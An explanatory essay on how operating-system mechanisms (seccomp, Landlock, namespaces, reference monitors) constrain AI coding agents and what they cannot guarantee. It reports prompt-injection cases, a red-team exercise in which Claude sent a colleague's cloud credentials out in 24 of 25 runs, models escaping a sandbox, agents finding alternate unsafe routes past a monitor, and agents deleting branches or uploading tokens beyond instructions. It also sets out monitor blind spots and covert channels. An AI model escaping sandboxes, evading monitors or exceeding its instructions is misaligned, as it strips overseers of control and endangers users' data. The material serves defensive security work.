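# What operating system enforcement can and cannot guarantee about agent behaviour

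## How an agent acts through an operating system

An AI agent is a language model together with a program that runs the model's tool calls, such as shell commands, file edits and web requests. The model produces only text, and the program acts on that text through the operating system, which can block the action. Operating systems have kept users and programs apart on shared machines since the 1960s, and engineers now apply the same mechanisms to agents. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as an untrusted user whose requests the system must check because an attacker may have deceived it.

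How much protection operating system enforcement gives depends on what information reaches each layer of the system and what that layer can block. Even a small request such as "run the tests" passes through every layer.

### From text to process

Suppose a developer has asked a coding agent to fix a bug, and the next step is to run the project's tests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent loop, an ordinary program on the developer's machine, sends the conversation so far to the model. The model returns a tool call, which here is structured text naming the shell tool, the command, the working directory and a time limit. The loop runs the command, appends the output to the conversation and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a message for the user instead of a tool call.

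The model's output doesn't affect the computer until the loop acts on it. Training and prompts influence that output, but the loop is the first component that can refuse to carry it out. The loop also has more context than any layer beneath it, including the user's request, the history, and the command as written. It can check the command against a list, have a second model judge it, or ask the user. But it doesn't have access to the command's effect. For example, "Run the tests" starts a test runner, which executes whatever the test files contain, including code that the model wrote a minute ago or that a stranger published last week. A rule that approves every Python command likewise approves whatever code those commands run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company's coding agent drops such rules when a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe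 and unsafe, takes over approvals.

Some tool calls leave this path immediately. In Codex, the sandbox covers only the built-in shell tool. Tools from MCP servers, which are separate programs that give an agent extra functions through a common protocol, have to enforce their own limits.

To run the command, the loop starts a process, which is a running program with its own memory. On Linux this usually takes two steps. The fork call creates a child process by duplicating the calling process, and the Linux man-pages' *fork(2)* entry specifies that the two have separate memory, so writes by one do not affect the other. A second call, execve, replaces the child's program with the test runner. The child also receives copies of its parent's open file descriptors, the handles a process uses to access files it has already opened. It therefore inherits access as well as limits, and a carelessly written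 launcher can leave the tests with access to an open file that the rules would have stopped them from opening themselves.

The child process also inherits its parent's numeric user and group IDs. The kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, checks these IDs when a process tries to open a file or send a signal to another process, as the Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)* entry explains. By default the tests run under the developer's user ID, so file permissions keep them out of other people's files but not the developer's. If a test reads the developer's saved passwords, the kernel treats the access as the developer's own.

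A sandbox therefore has to add limits to the process, and the limits have to survive whatever the process does next. A test suite may start a compiler, a package installer, a database and a few hundred short-lived helpers, none of which pass through the agent loop. If a limit bound only the first process, code could shed it by starting a second. Linux prevents this by making children inherit their parent's restrictions, but there is an old exception to deal with: some program files carry a mark that makes them run with their owner's privileges, often the administrator's, whoever starts them. The Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag* describes the remedy, a bit that any process can set on itself, that all its descendants inherit and that none of them can unset. With the bit on, starting a program grants no new privilege. (It does not remove privileges that the process already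 holds.)

Landlock, a Linux feature that lets an unprivileged process restrict its own later access, is also one-way. *Landlock LSM* (Salaün, 2026) explains that each new ruleset adds a layer and that an access is allowed only if every layer allows it. If the parent's rules allow the set of accesses A and the child adds a ruleset that allows B, the child keeps A ∩ B, which is never larger than A.

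However, a process passes its limits only to its descendants. If it asks a service already running elsewhere on the machine to start a program, the new program is the service's child and runs under the service's limits. Pirch and colleagues met this problem when they monitored agents that use Docker, which runs software in containers. Docker's background service starts the containers, so a monitor that followed only the agent's descendants would have missed them.

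### From system call to network

Once the tests are running, they can compute anything in their own memory without involving the kernel. To open a file, start another process or reach the network, they must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel in a fixed format. The kernel can then identify the process making the call, its user ID, the requested operation and the object. With this information the kernel can act as a reference monitor, which *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) describes as a guard that examines each request for an object and decides by rule whether to grant it. The kernel cannot judge a request's purpose from this information, because a write to a source file has the same form whether it repairs the program or sabotages it.

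In some products, the agent's requests go to the guest kernel of a virtual machine instead of the host's kernel. A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, uses hardware support to isolate the guest from the host. Anthropic's May 2026 post *How we contain Claude across products* describes this arrangement in Claude Cowork, the company's agent for general office work. The guest has its own file system and process table, and the only host folders available inside it are the one the user selected and the agent's settings folder.

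A hypervisor handles memory, virtual devices and shared folders. It can withhold a folder or a network connection altogether, but it cannot easily attribute a request to one program in the guest. When corporate security teams evaluated Cowork, their monitoring software on the host showed only a single opaque process where the agent was running. However, the boundary does not depend on the guest kernel. Two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms sit outside that kernel, and by Anthropic's account they would keep working even if the agent gained full administrative control of the guest.

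If the tests download a package, the request reaches the network, where a firewall or proxy can apply egress control, which restricts the outside destinations the sandbox may contact. At the proxy, "run the tests" appears as a connection to a package server. The destination address, usually a domain name, and the amount of traffic are visible there, but encryption hides the rest unless the proxy decrypts the connection.

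Lower layers have less information about what an action is for, but they cover more of the agent's behaviour. The agent loop has access to the user's request but checks only the calls that pass through it. Every process in the sandbox, including any that nobody planned, has to go through the kernel, which has no record of the request.

The output then returns to the loop, which appends the test results to the conversation for the model to read with everything else. This exposes the agent to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content the agent reads and the model follows them. A web page, a project's documentation or an error message can carry such instructions. Computers can mark a region of memory as data and refuse to execute it. Pirch and colleagues point out that language models have no robust equivalent, since instructions and data share one stream of text and current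 models cannot reliably separate them.

### What a guarantee is

A guarantee, in the sense that matters here, is a conditional statement. Whatever the code inside does, a stated event cannot happen, provided that a named trusted computing base is correct and correctly configured. With E for the event and T for the trusted computing base:

*For every program p that runs inside: if T is correct and correctly configured, E does not occur.*

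The statement covers every program, including the tests, anything the model might write and anything an attacker might get the model to write, so it doesn't depend on any assumption about the model.

*Computer Security in the Real World* (Lampson) defines the trusted computing base as the hardware, software and setup information on which a system's security depends. What it includes depends on the policy. If an office network's policy is only that its machines may reach the web and nothing may come in, the trusted computing base is the firewall and its settings, and faults in the computers behind it don't break the policy. If the policy also forbids running downloaded software, the trusted computing base includes the browsers and their settings too. On a Unix machine where users may read system folders and change only their own, it includes the hardware, the kernel, the password file, the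 folder permissions and every program that can write to a system folder.

A guarantee that the tests an agent runs cannot write outside the project folder depends on the processor, the kernel, the rule itself and the program that installs the rule before the tests start. It may also depend on people. In Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply the sandbox to each command, and Anthropic notes that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can lead that process to run a command outside the sandbox. The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent loop inside a virtual machine, where no component had the authority to grant an exception. Because any failure while the virtual machine started left users without a working agent, Anthropic later moved the loop out but kept code execution inside.

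Even a mathematical proof holds only if its assumptions do. Klein (2009) presented seL4, a very small kernel with a machine-checked proof that its code matches its specification, and listed the proof's assumptions: that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware all work correctly. Later work removed the compiler from the list on some processors. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof that secrets do not leak covers only the channels in its model, which do not include timing.

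Linux has no comparable proof. For most agents, then, "T is correct" is an assumption based on careful engineering and on the years attackers have already spent looking for flaws. An agent can also test that assumption itself, since Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task.

Unlike operating system enforcement, training, prompts and classifiers change how likely an action is. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a prompt injection benchmark from the company Gray Swan succeeded in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, and in about 5–6% of cases when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports much better results for three newer Claude models with the classifier on. The firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any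 of the three models. The developer Simon Willison, who had predicted a disaster in coding-agent security for 2026, responded that he "would love to believe" Anthropic had solved the problem.

Zero in 720 is strong evidence about those 72 scenarios, but it does not extend to every program. The testers had also tuned the attacks against an older model, so the result does not show how the newer models would fare against someone who adapts to them. Classifiers also miss cases that involve no attacker. An earlier version of this classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but then wrongly treated something in the session as the user's consent.

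Guarantees also fail when their condition is false, but this requires a flaw in a named component or its settings, which someone can find and repair. A classifier can fail on an unusual sentence even when every component works as designed.

### Three sources of harm and one boundary

Anthropic groups the harms an agent can do by their source. Users can misuse the agent, either maliciously or by having it run a destructive command they do not understand. The model can misbehave by taking a harmful action nobody asked for. Outside attackers can plant instructions in what the agent reads (prompt injection) or attack the surrounding software in conventional ways. The misbehaviour Anthropic describes from its own incident log was overeager rather than hostile. In one case an agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misinterpreting an instruction, and in another an agent uploaded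 an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

A classifier that judges consent has to work out what the user wanted, but the kernel applies its rules without any information about motive. The kernel receives the same request to open a credentials file whether a careless user, a mistaken model or an attacker caused it, so one rule refuses the request in all three cases. Keeping the credentials out of the sandbox is better still, because the agent then has no credentials file to open.

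In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher persuaded a colleague by email to launch Claude Code with a ready-made prompt. Among routine setup steps, the prompt told the agent to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from an attacker but arrived through the user, so defences that compare an action with the user's wishes had no mismatch to detect. A file rule blocking access to the credentials would have prevented the theft regardless of who gave the instruction, because a process cannot send a file it cannot open.

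The sandbox is weakest against the user, because someone who controls the machine can loosen its restrictions or switch it off. It restrains users only where somebody else, usually an administrator, controls the settings.

Another option is to ask the user each time. Claude Code did this at first, and Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as the prompts accumulated. By August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate alone is weak evidence that users are careless. Anthropic also ran a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers, in which the software replaced the text of one permission prompt partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or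 more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers weren't risking their own code, so developers at work may be more careful. Still, the decline over a session is hard to explain except by fatigue. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do seem to push back when they can judge what they are asked to approve. They mostly can't judge a stream of individual shell commands.

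That is a good reason to move enforcement lower, where checks don't become less reliable with repetition. But a lower layer can apply only rules about the things it handles, such as processes, operations and files. It can enforce "No writes outside the project folder" but not "Delete only the branches the user meant", because a mistaken deletion can reach a permitted server as a well-formed request with valid credentials. An operator therefore has to work out which unwanted events can be described using only the information that reaches the lower layer.

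## Which properties any monitor can enforce

Whether a layer can enforce a rule depends on the rule and on how well engineers built the layer. Computer scientists studied both long before AI agents existed. Their results also apply to agents because those results don't depend on what the controlled program intends.

### Anderson's three requirements

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Its systems could keep outsiders away, but they had little defence against a legitimate user who wrote programs to attack the operating system from inside. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor that would check every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs, and set three requirements for the mechanism that implements it:

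- Programs must not be able to tamper with it.
- Every reference must go through it. If some programs run with the check suspended, they become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the other requirements too.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

Anderson then applied the requirements to GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the program had to call the supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with that memory check switched off. The supervisor could not itself qualify as the monitor because, with its supporting software, it came to 200,000–300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. Test teams had also broken into it several times. Anderson was wary of such tests as evidence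 of security, since they can find flaws but a failed break-in leaves the system's security unknown.

Some current agents fail the tamper-proofing requirement in a similar way. Pirch and colleagues examined four agents that run on users' own machines (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) and found that all four enforce file access rules at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text. An attacker who takes over that code therefore already has the privileges needed to interfere with the check.

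*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves that a monitor keeps every run within a stated contract whatever actions the agent proposes, so the proof applies to any model. The result holds if the relevant actions pass through the monitor and the software in front of it translates them correctly into events.

### Why a halting monitor enforces only safety properties

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows what a mechanism can enforce if it only watches a program's steps and halts the program when the next step would break the rule. Reference monitors, firewalls and most other operating system defences work this way.

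A run is a finite or infinite sequence of events, σ = e₁ e₂ e₃ …, and σ[..i] denotes its first i events. The events can be system calls, memory accesses or network connections, depending on the layer. Schneider defines a policy as a predicate on sets of runs, which is applied to the set of all runs a program might produce. Many policies only require that each run satisfy some predicate P, and Schneider calls these policies properties. A monitor observes only the current run, so it cannot enforce a policy that is not a property.

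Most properties are still out of reach. P is a safety property if every violation happens at an identifiable point and nothing afterwards can undo it:

*If P(σ) is false, then for some i, P(σ[..i] τ) is false for every continuation τ.*

If a monitor enforces P exactly, halting every run that would violate P and no others, then P must be a safety property. When a run σ violates P, the monitor must halt it after finitely many events, say when eᵢ is about to happen, and its decision can depend only on σ[..i]. It therefore halts every other run that begins with the same i events. Since it never halts an acceptable run, all of those runs must violate P, as the definition of a safety property requires.

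The monitor cannot allow a bad step on the grounds that a later step will repair it, because it cannot predict whether the program will stop before the repair.

The converse holds if the monitor can compute whether each finite run satisfies P, it can block every event, and doing nothing satisfies P. The monitor then halts the program just before the first event that would make the run so far violate P.

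Access control passes the test, since a forbidden access is a definite event that cannot be undone. Two monitors that enforce safety properties can run together and enforce both, as Landlock's layers do. A monitor that enforces a stricter rule than P also enforces P, but stops some runs that P allows. At the extreme, a monitor that never lets the program start enforces every safety property that permits doing nothing. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) applies the theory to gates that check an agent's tool calls before they run, and weighs the safety gained against the compliant actions blocked.

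### A rule with two states

Suppose an operator wants to keep an agent from leaking a file of passwords and keys, and chooses the rule "no network send after reading the secrets file". Schneider uses almost the same rule to introduce security automata, which are simple machines that read a run one event at a time. In each state the automaton permits certain events, and it halts the program on any other. This rule needs two states:

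| State | Program reads the secrets file | Program sends to the network | Program does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet read | Allow, and change state to "Read" | Allow | Allow |
| Read | Allow | Halt | Allow |

An agent deceived by a planted instruction might read the file and then try to send its contents to an outside address. The read changes the automaton's state, so the automaton halts the program before the send.

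Now suppose the test suite opens the secrets file to check that it has an entry for each service, then requests a missing library from a package server. The request contains nothing from the file, but the automaton halts this run too, because a send follows a read. If the tests had fetched the library first, the automaton would have allowed the same work, so an operator can often avoid the false alarm by scheduling downloads before anything opens the file.

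The automaton needs only one bit of memory, but what it catches depends on how "read" and "send" are defined. Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden, and that the definition has to include every one. If the tests copy a password into a log and a different program uploads the log overnight, an automaton that follows only the tests will miss the leak. Researchers have built information-flow systems for agents that track data across such steps. Agents can also find the gaps without an attacker's help. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes measurements on τ-Bench, a benchmark for tool-using agents, in which models found other unsafe routes after a monitor had blocked the direct one.

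### Holding events back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, studied monitors that can suppress an event or insert one of their own, as well as halt the program. They required that such a monitor's output always satisfy the policy (soundness) and that the monitor preserve the meaning of any run that already satisfied the policy (transparency).

Their main example is a market where anyone who takes n apples must pay for n apples, either before or after taking them. This is not a safety property, because a run in which a customer has taken apples without paying violates the rule, but a later payment can correct it. If a customer takes the apples first, a monitor that can only halt the run may either let someone leave without paying or stop someone who would have paid. An edit automaton can suppress the taking until the customer pays, then insert it together with the payment.

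A monitor can withhold a program's actions until the run so far is acceptable and then release them all at once. Ligatti and colleagues prove that this method enforces any computable property of finite runs. For runs that may go on forever, *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) shows that the method enforces renewal properties, where an infinite run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes are. These include every safety property and some others, such as "a program that does anything eventually performs an audit".

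A coding agent can work this way. It edits a scratch copy of the project, and the sandbox copies the changes into the real project only when the tests pass, so the real project never contains the agent's half-finished work.

But the monitor has to be able to fake the results of the events it holds back. Ligatti and colleagues prove that if a monitor must pass on each acceptable event before the next one arrives, and the program can produce any sequence of events, the monitor can enforce only safety properties, even if it can suppress and insert events. A program usually waits for the answer to a system call before it continues. For a file write, the sandbox can supply a convincing answer from the scratch copy. It cannot do this for an email, as Ligatti and colleagues point out, because the monitor would have to send the message to get the reply and could not then take it back. Holding events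 back therefore works best for effects that stay inside the sandbox, and much less well for the network.

### Finishing the task

"The agent eventually finishes the task" is a liveness property, which means that any finite run can be extended to one that satisfies it. However long the agent has run without finishing, it might still finish. No finite run therefore violates the property, and a halting monitor never has grounds to act, since halting the agent would guarantee that it fails to finish. Clarkson and Schneider (2009) recall in *Hyperproperties* that every property of single runs combines a safety property with a liveness property. If the operator wants the agent to finish the task without opening private files, a monitor can enforce the restriction on opening files.

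A requirement to finish a task becomes a safety property when it has a deadline. If the rule is "No run reaches 1,000 steps with the task unfinished", no later step can repair a run that has broken it. A monitor can enforce this rule by halting the agent at step 999, but the user still has no finished task. The deadline does limit how much the agent can spend or damage while failing.

Schneider also shows that no monitor of this kind can guarantee service within a fixed number of seconds, even though that guarantee is a safety property. The passing of time is itself an event in the run, and halting the program does not prevent it. A monitor can enforce "The agent does nothing after 60 seconds", since that rule restricts only the agent. The time limit that Codex attaches to a shell command is one such rule.

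### Secrets and pairs of runs

The two-state rule was a substitute for what the operator wanted, which is that nothing the agent sends depends on the secret. For example, program A reads a secret bit and then always sends 1, while program B reads the bit and then sends it. If the secret is 1, both programs read and then send 1, so their runs are identical. Only B leaks the secret, but finding that out requires asking what would have happened if the secret had been 0. A would still have sent 1, and B would have sent 0.

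Conditions of this kind are known as noninterference. For a program whose messages depend only on its inputs, one version is:

*For any two runs σ and σ′ that begin alike except for the secret, the messages sent in σ and σ′ are the same.*

Clarkson and Schneider call a policy on sets of runs a hyperproperty. Violating the condition above takes a pair of runs. They prove that checking such a condition on one program amounts to checking an ordinary safety property on two copies of it running side by side. This helps somebody who can analyse the program in advance, but a monitor attached to one live run has no second run to compare it with.

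For some versions of secrecy, halting a system can make it less secure. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the secret bit, choosing among them unpredictably. The set of possible outputs is the same whatever the secret is. But if all runs are removed except those that output the secret, the remaining system leaks it every time. A monitor works by removing runs, which never breaks a safety property but can break a requirement about which outputs remain possible.

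A monitor that sees only one run therefore has to approximate noninterference with a stricter rule. The rule against sending after a read, for example, stops program B but also the harmless program A. Schneider notes that every monitor that is said to prevent information flow by halting programs in fact enforces a substitute of this kind. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) applies this point to the guardrails on AI agents. These are execution monitors in Schneider's sense, so they cannot enforce a limit on the purpose of an action if the definition of that limit relies on comparing runs.

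### The confinement problem

Even the stricter rule covers only the events that somebody has classed as sending. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives confidential data to a service program and wants to be sure the program does not leak the data to the program's owner. If the service computes a wrong answer, the customer at least has the answer as evidence, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign.

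Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups. Storage channels use anything that the service can change and another program can read, such as files, messages and file locks. Opening a file for reading can prevent another program from opening it for writing, which that program can detect. Legitimate channels carry information that the owner is supposed to receive. Lampson's example is the bill, whose amount could encode part of the customer's data. Covert channels were never meant to carry information. If the service alternates between heavy computing and heavy disk use, a program running at the same time can detect the changes in speed and read them as a signal.

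Total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program, would close all of these channels, but Lampson thought it impractical because even ordinary requests to the operating system count as calls. The alternative is to let the program call the operating system and trust the system to block every channel. Storage channels are fairly easy to block once someone has found them. For example, the system can block the file-lock channel by giving the reader a private copy of the file, so that a writer notices nothing. Finding them all is difficult, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could do so in a system of even moderate complexity. A service that two sandboxes can both write to is a storage channel between them, whatever its intended purpose.

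Lampson proposed masking for legitimate and covert channels, where the customer decides in advance what each channel will carry. For example, the customer fixes the price before the work starts, so the program can't leak anything through the bill. To mask the load on the machine, the system has to hold the program to a fixed pattern of activity by slowing it down or adding unnecessary disk accesses. This may use a lot of the machine's resources, and it takes fewer to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

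Suppose a sandbox may only request packages from one server, which offers 1,024 of them. Each choice of package can convey up to log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits to anyone who observes the requests, so 26 requests are enough to leak a 256-bit key. Limiting the sandbox to one request a minute would slow the leak to about 26 minutes but not prevent it. If the operator instead fixes the list of packages and the download times before the key enters the sandbox, the requests no longer depend on the key and so cannot reveal it.

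Timing is harder to fix in advance, because almost everything a program does affects how long something else takes. Processor caches shared between virtual machines cause the same problem in hardware.

### Behaviours that produce the same events

Programs A and B defeated the monitor because their events were identical. The same reasoning applies to any rule at any layer.

Let b and b′ be two complete behaviours, including the conversation, the computation and what the user wanted. Let E(b) be the sequence of events that b produces at some layer if the layer refuses nothing. A rule at that layer is a function R that takes the events so far, including the one now requested, and returns "allow" or "refuse".

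*If E(b) = E(b′), then R allows both behaviours or refuses both.*

The proof is by induction on events. The first event is the same in b and b′, so R either allows it in both or refuses it in both. If R has allowed the first i − 1 events, the next request and everything before it are also the same in both, so R again makes the same decision. Therefore R either refuses both behaviours at the same event or refuses neither.

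If two behaviours produce the same events at the layer a monitor R observes, R cannot distinguish them, however complex it is. This holds even if R remembers the entire run and is a large neural network that reads every event at that layer. If R makes random choices, it refuses both behaviours with the same probability. R can treat the behaviours differently only if the system is changed so that they produce different events.

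One way to do this is to rearrange the system. If the operator gives the agent a user ID of its own instead of the developer's, the agent's read of a password file carries a different identity from the developer's, and an ordinary file permission can refuse it. Another way is to move the check to a layer with more information. For a mistaken deletion of a remote branch that layer is the agent loop, since the conversation may show which branch the user meant. (If the user never wrote that down, the loop can't tell either.)

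The argument applies only when the events are identical. A repair and an act of sabotage produce the same write event only if the layer's events leave out the bytes written. If events include those bytes, the obstacle is instead that nobody knows how to write a rule that recognises sabotage.

### Three limits with different remedies

An operator may be unable to enforce a rule because it is not a safety property, because the monitor cannot observe the relevant event at its layer, or because nobody can write the rule down.

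| What the operator wants | What prevents it | What a lower layer can enforce instead |
|---|---|---|
| The agent eventually finishes the task | It is not a safety property | The agent does nothing after a time limit |
| Nothing the agent sends depends on the secret | It is not a safety property, because it compares runs | The agent sends nothing after reading the secret |
| The agent deletes only the branches the user meant | The user's meaning is invisible to the kernel | The agent holds no credential that can delete branches |
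| The agent's code contains no sabotage | Nobody can write the rule | The agent writes only inside the project folder |

More detailed monitoring helps when a monitor does not observe an event, but it does not make a liveness property enforceable. If the rule an operator wants is not a safety property, the operator has to enforce a substitute and accept that it will stop some harmless runs.

Rules are hard to write even for goals much less vague than preventing sabotage. *Tether* (2026) describes a policy engine that monitors agents at the system level. The policy in its experiments has 24 rules and many allowlists and path exemptions, and seven of the rules are for protecting secrets. To catch mistakes in the policy, the operator describes a bad state, and a language model either writes a proof that the policy never lets a run reach that state or looks for a run that does. The proof checker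 Lean verifies the proof, so a mistake by the language model cannot get an invalid proof accepted.

This helps when rules interact in ways their author did not expect. The operator still has to describe the bad state correctly, because a proof about the wrong description gives no protection. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) also notes that a formal agreement may miss the intended objective. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* finds the same gap across the field, where most systems verify that individual actions are safe but none reliably extends this to whole tasks at scale. Lampson described a version of the problem in 1973. A confined service may leak nothing and still not do what its owner advertised, and Lampson saw no general technical solution to this short of certifying the program itself.

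## System call filters, file rules and containers

The Linux kernel can restrict a process in several ways. Seccomp filters its system calls, Landlock limits the files and ports it can use, and namespaces hide parts of the machine from it. Each mechanism works with different information, so sandboxes for agents usually combine them.

### Seccomp and raw numbers

A seccomp filter is a small program that the kernel runs before carrying out each system call a process makes. A launcher normally installs the filter after creating the child process and before loading the test runner, so the tests never run without it. The kernel gives the filter a short record containing the call's number, the processor architecture and up to six arguments as raw numbers. The filter needs the architecture because the same call number can mean different things in 32-bit and 64-bit programs, so a filter that ignored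 the architecture might allow a call it was meant to block.

The filter then returns a verdict, which can allow the call, make it fail with an error code, kill the process or refer the call to another process. A few other verdicts exist for logging and debugging. If a process has several filters, the kernel runs them all and applies the strictest verdict. Child processes inherit the filters, which stay in place when a process loads a new program. No process can remove a filter. An unprivileged process must turn on the no-new-privileges bit before installing a filter.

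When the tests create a network socket, one of the system call's arguments is a number for the type of network, so a filter can permit sockets for local communication and refuse sockets for the internet. When the tests open README.md, the filter receives the memory address where the file's name is stored, but not the name itself. Filters cannot follow such pointers and can evaluate only the numbers themselves, as the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* explains. If the same piece of memory held the path of the developer's password file, the filter would receive identical input and have to make the same decision. The destination of a connection is also stored in memory, so a filter can refuse all connections but can't allow connections to some servers and refuse others.

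Seccomp's restriction to the raw numbers in a system call protects against a check-then-use race, in which data changes after a program checks it but before the kernel uses it. For example, one thread in a process asks to open README.md, and a checker reads the name and approves it. Before the kernel reads the name, another thread, which shares the same memory, replaces it, and the kernel opens a file that nobody approved. The raw numbers cannot change this way because the kernel has already copied them. Seccomp can therefore express fewer rules, but its decision always applies to the call the kernel carries out.

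A filter also keeps no record of earlier calls, so a single filter cannot enforce the rule "no network send after reading the secrets file", even if it could recognise the file. A cooperative program could add a stricter filter to itself right after the read, but a hostile program would not.

The Linux kernel's seccomp documentation describes system call filtering as a way to expose less of the kernel, and says it is not a sandbox. Linux has several hundred system calls, and a test suite needs only some of them. If the filter refuses the rest, the filtered code can't reach flaws in the parts of the kernel behind them. Much of seccomp's value is therefore that it makes the trusted computing base less likely to fail.

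### Referring a call to a supervisor

Since version 5.0, Linux has let a filter refer a system call to a supervisor, an ordinary process that can read the caller's memory. According to the Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* entry, the kernel pauses the calling thread and sends the supervisor the record that the filter received, along with the thread's ID and a unique identifier for the notification. The supervisor follows the pointer, reads the file name and replies. It can supply its own result, such as an error, in which case the kernel never executes the call. Since version 5.5, it can also tell the kernel to execute the call.

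Letting the call continue brings back the race condition, because the kernel reads the file name again from the program's memory, and the program may have changed it while the supervisor was checking it. The Linux man-pages warn that the mechanism cannot be used to implement a security policy. A supervisor should let a call continue only if the kernel or another mechanism is certain to block a harmful version anyway.

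The supervisor can also read the wrong data because of timing. If the calling thread dies and Linux gives its ID to a new thread, the supervisor may open the memory of an unrelated process. If a signal interrupts the call, the program may reuse the memory before the supervisor reads it. After every read, the supervisor therefore has to check with the kernel that the notification is still valid before acting on the data.

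The mechanism is intended to let a privileged supervisor do things for a program that the program may not do itself, such as attaching a disk for a container, rather than to restrict the program. It also makes a safe check possible. The supervisor can copy the argument, check the copy and then use it to perform the operation itself. If the program later changes the argument in its own memory, the operation is unaffected, because the supervisor does not read that memory again.

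### Landlock's file and port rules

Landlock can enforce file rules that seccomp cannot, because the kernel applies them after it has worked out which file a name refers to. The kernel does not read the name again before opening the file, so a program cannot switch names between the check and the use.

*Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) explains how a process builds a ruleset. The process first lists the kinds of access the ruleset will control, such as reading files, deleting folders or making network connections to TCP ports. It then adds rules that grant some of these kinds of access to a folder and everything beneath it, or to a port. Once the ruleset is in force, the kernel refuses any access of a listed kind unless a rule grants it, but the ruleset doesn't restrict unlisted kinds.

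For the test suite, the launcher might restrict reading, writing and running files to what its rules allow. One rule lets the tests read and run programs under /usr, and another lets them read and write in the project folder. If a test tries to open the developer's password file, the kernel refuses because no rule grants access.

A Landlock ruleset can also stop a process from sending signals to processes outside its sandbox or connecting to certain local sockets that they have opened. Landlock also stops a sandboxed process from attaching to a less restricted process as a debugger, which would let the sandboxed process take it over.

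Landlock first appeared in Linux 5.13, and its developers have widened it in numbered versions:

| Landlock version | What rulesets gained |
|---|---|
| 1 | Control of reading, writing, running, creating and deleting files |
| 2 | Control of moving and linking files between folders |
| 3 | Control of truncation, which cuts a file short |
| 4 | TCP ports |
| 5 | Special commands to devices |
| 6 | Signals, and local sockets without a file name |
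| 8 | Enforcement on all threads of a process at once |
| 9 | Local sockets with a file name |
| 10 | UDP ports |

Older versions of Landlock can leave surprising gaps. Before version 3, for example, Landlock always allowed truncation, so an agent running under the developer's user ID could empty files outside the project even though Landlock stopped it from writing to them. Salaün recommends that applications check the version and use whatever protection the kernel supports. That makes sense for a text editor or a media player, whose users are better off with some protection than none. But an operator who relies on a particular rule has to make the launcher stop if the kernel can't enforce it.

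Even version 10 has gaps. Its network rules apply only to TCP and UDP, and they restrict ports, not addresses, so a process allowed to connect to TCP port 443 can reach practically every secure website. The kernel checks a file's permissions when a process opens it, not at each later read or write, so a file that the launcher left open stays usable after the ruleset takes effect. Many containers build their file system by merging layers with a Linux feature called OverlayFS. Landlock treats the layers and the merged file system separately, so a rule on one does not apply to the other.

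### Namespaces, bubblewrap and Seatbelt

Namespaces give a group of processes its own version of some part of the system, such as the mounted file systems, the list of processes or the network. If the launcher leaves the developer's home folder out of the sandbox's file system, the tests have no path to it and so can't open it. Similarly, in a network namespace with no outside connection, the tests have no network route to other machines.

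A Docker container combines namespaces with limits on memory and processor use, a seccomp filter and a packaged file system. Bubblewrap is a smaller tool that lets an ordinary user run a single command in a sandbox built from namespaces. macOS has no Linux namespaces, but sandboxing tools there can use Seatbelt, a built-in framework that restricts what a process may do with files and the network.

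Salaün points out that namespaces are not designed for access control and lack fine-grained restrictions. Their complexity can also cause security problems, particularly if untrusted processes can manipulate them. Some Linux distributions restrict namespaces for ordinary users, which can break sandboxes that rely on them. Since version 24.04, Ubuntu's default policy has stopped bubblewrap from creating the namespaces it needs, so an administrator has to add an exception before the sandbox works.

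### Sandlock

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines these mechanisms in a sandbox for the shell commands that agents run on developers' machines. It doesn't need administrator rights or namespaces. It is designed to make each decision at the earliest point where the decision can be sound. Anything known before the command starts goes into the kernel as a fixed rule, and a supervisor handles what depends on the command's behaviour. If neither can decide without a race condition, Sandlock blocks the operation.

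| Rule | Information the decision needs | Where Sandlock decides |
|---|---|---|
| Write only in the project folder | The file's location | Landlock |
| Connect only to TCP port 443 | The port number | Landlock |
| Never make a certain system call | The call number | Seccomp filter |
| Connect only to one named server | An address in the program's memory | Supervisor |
| End network access when the tests start | The command about to run | Supervisor |

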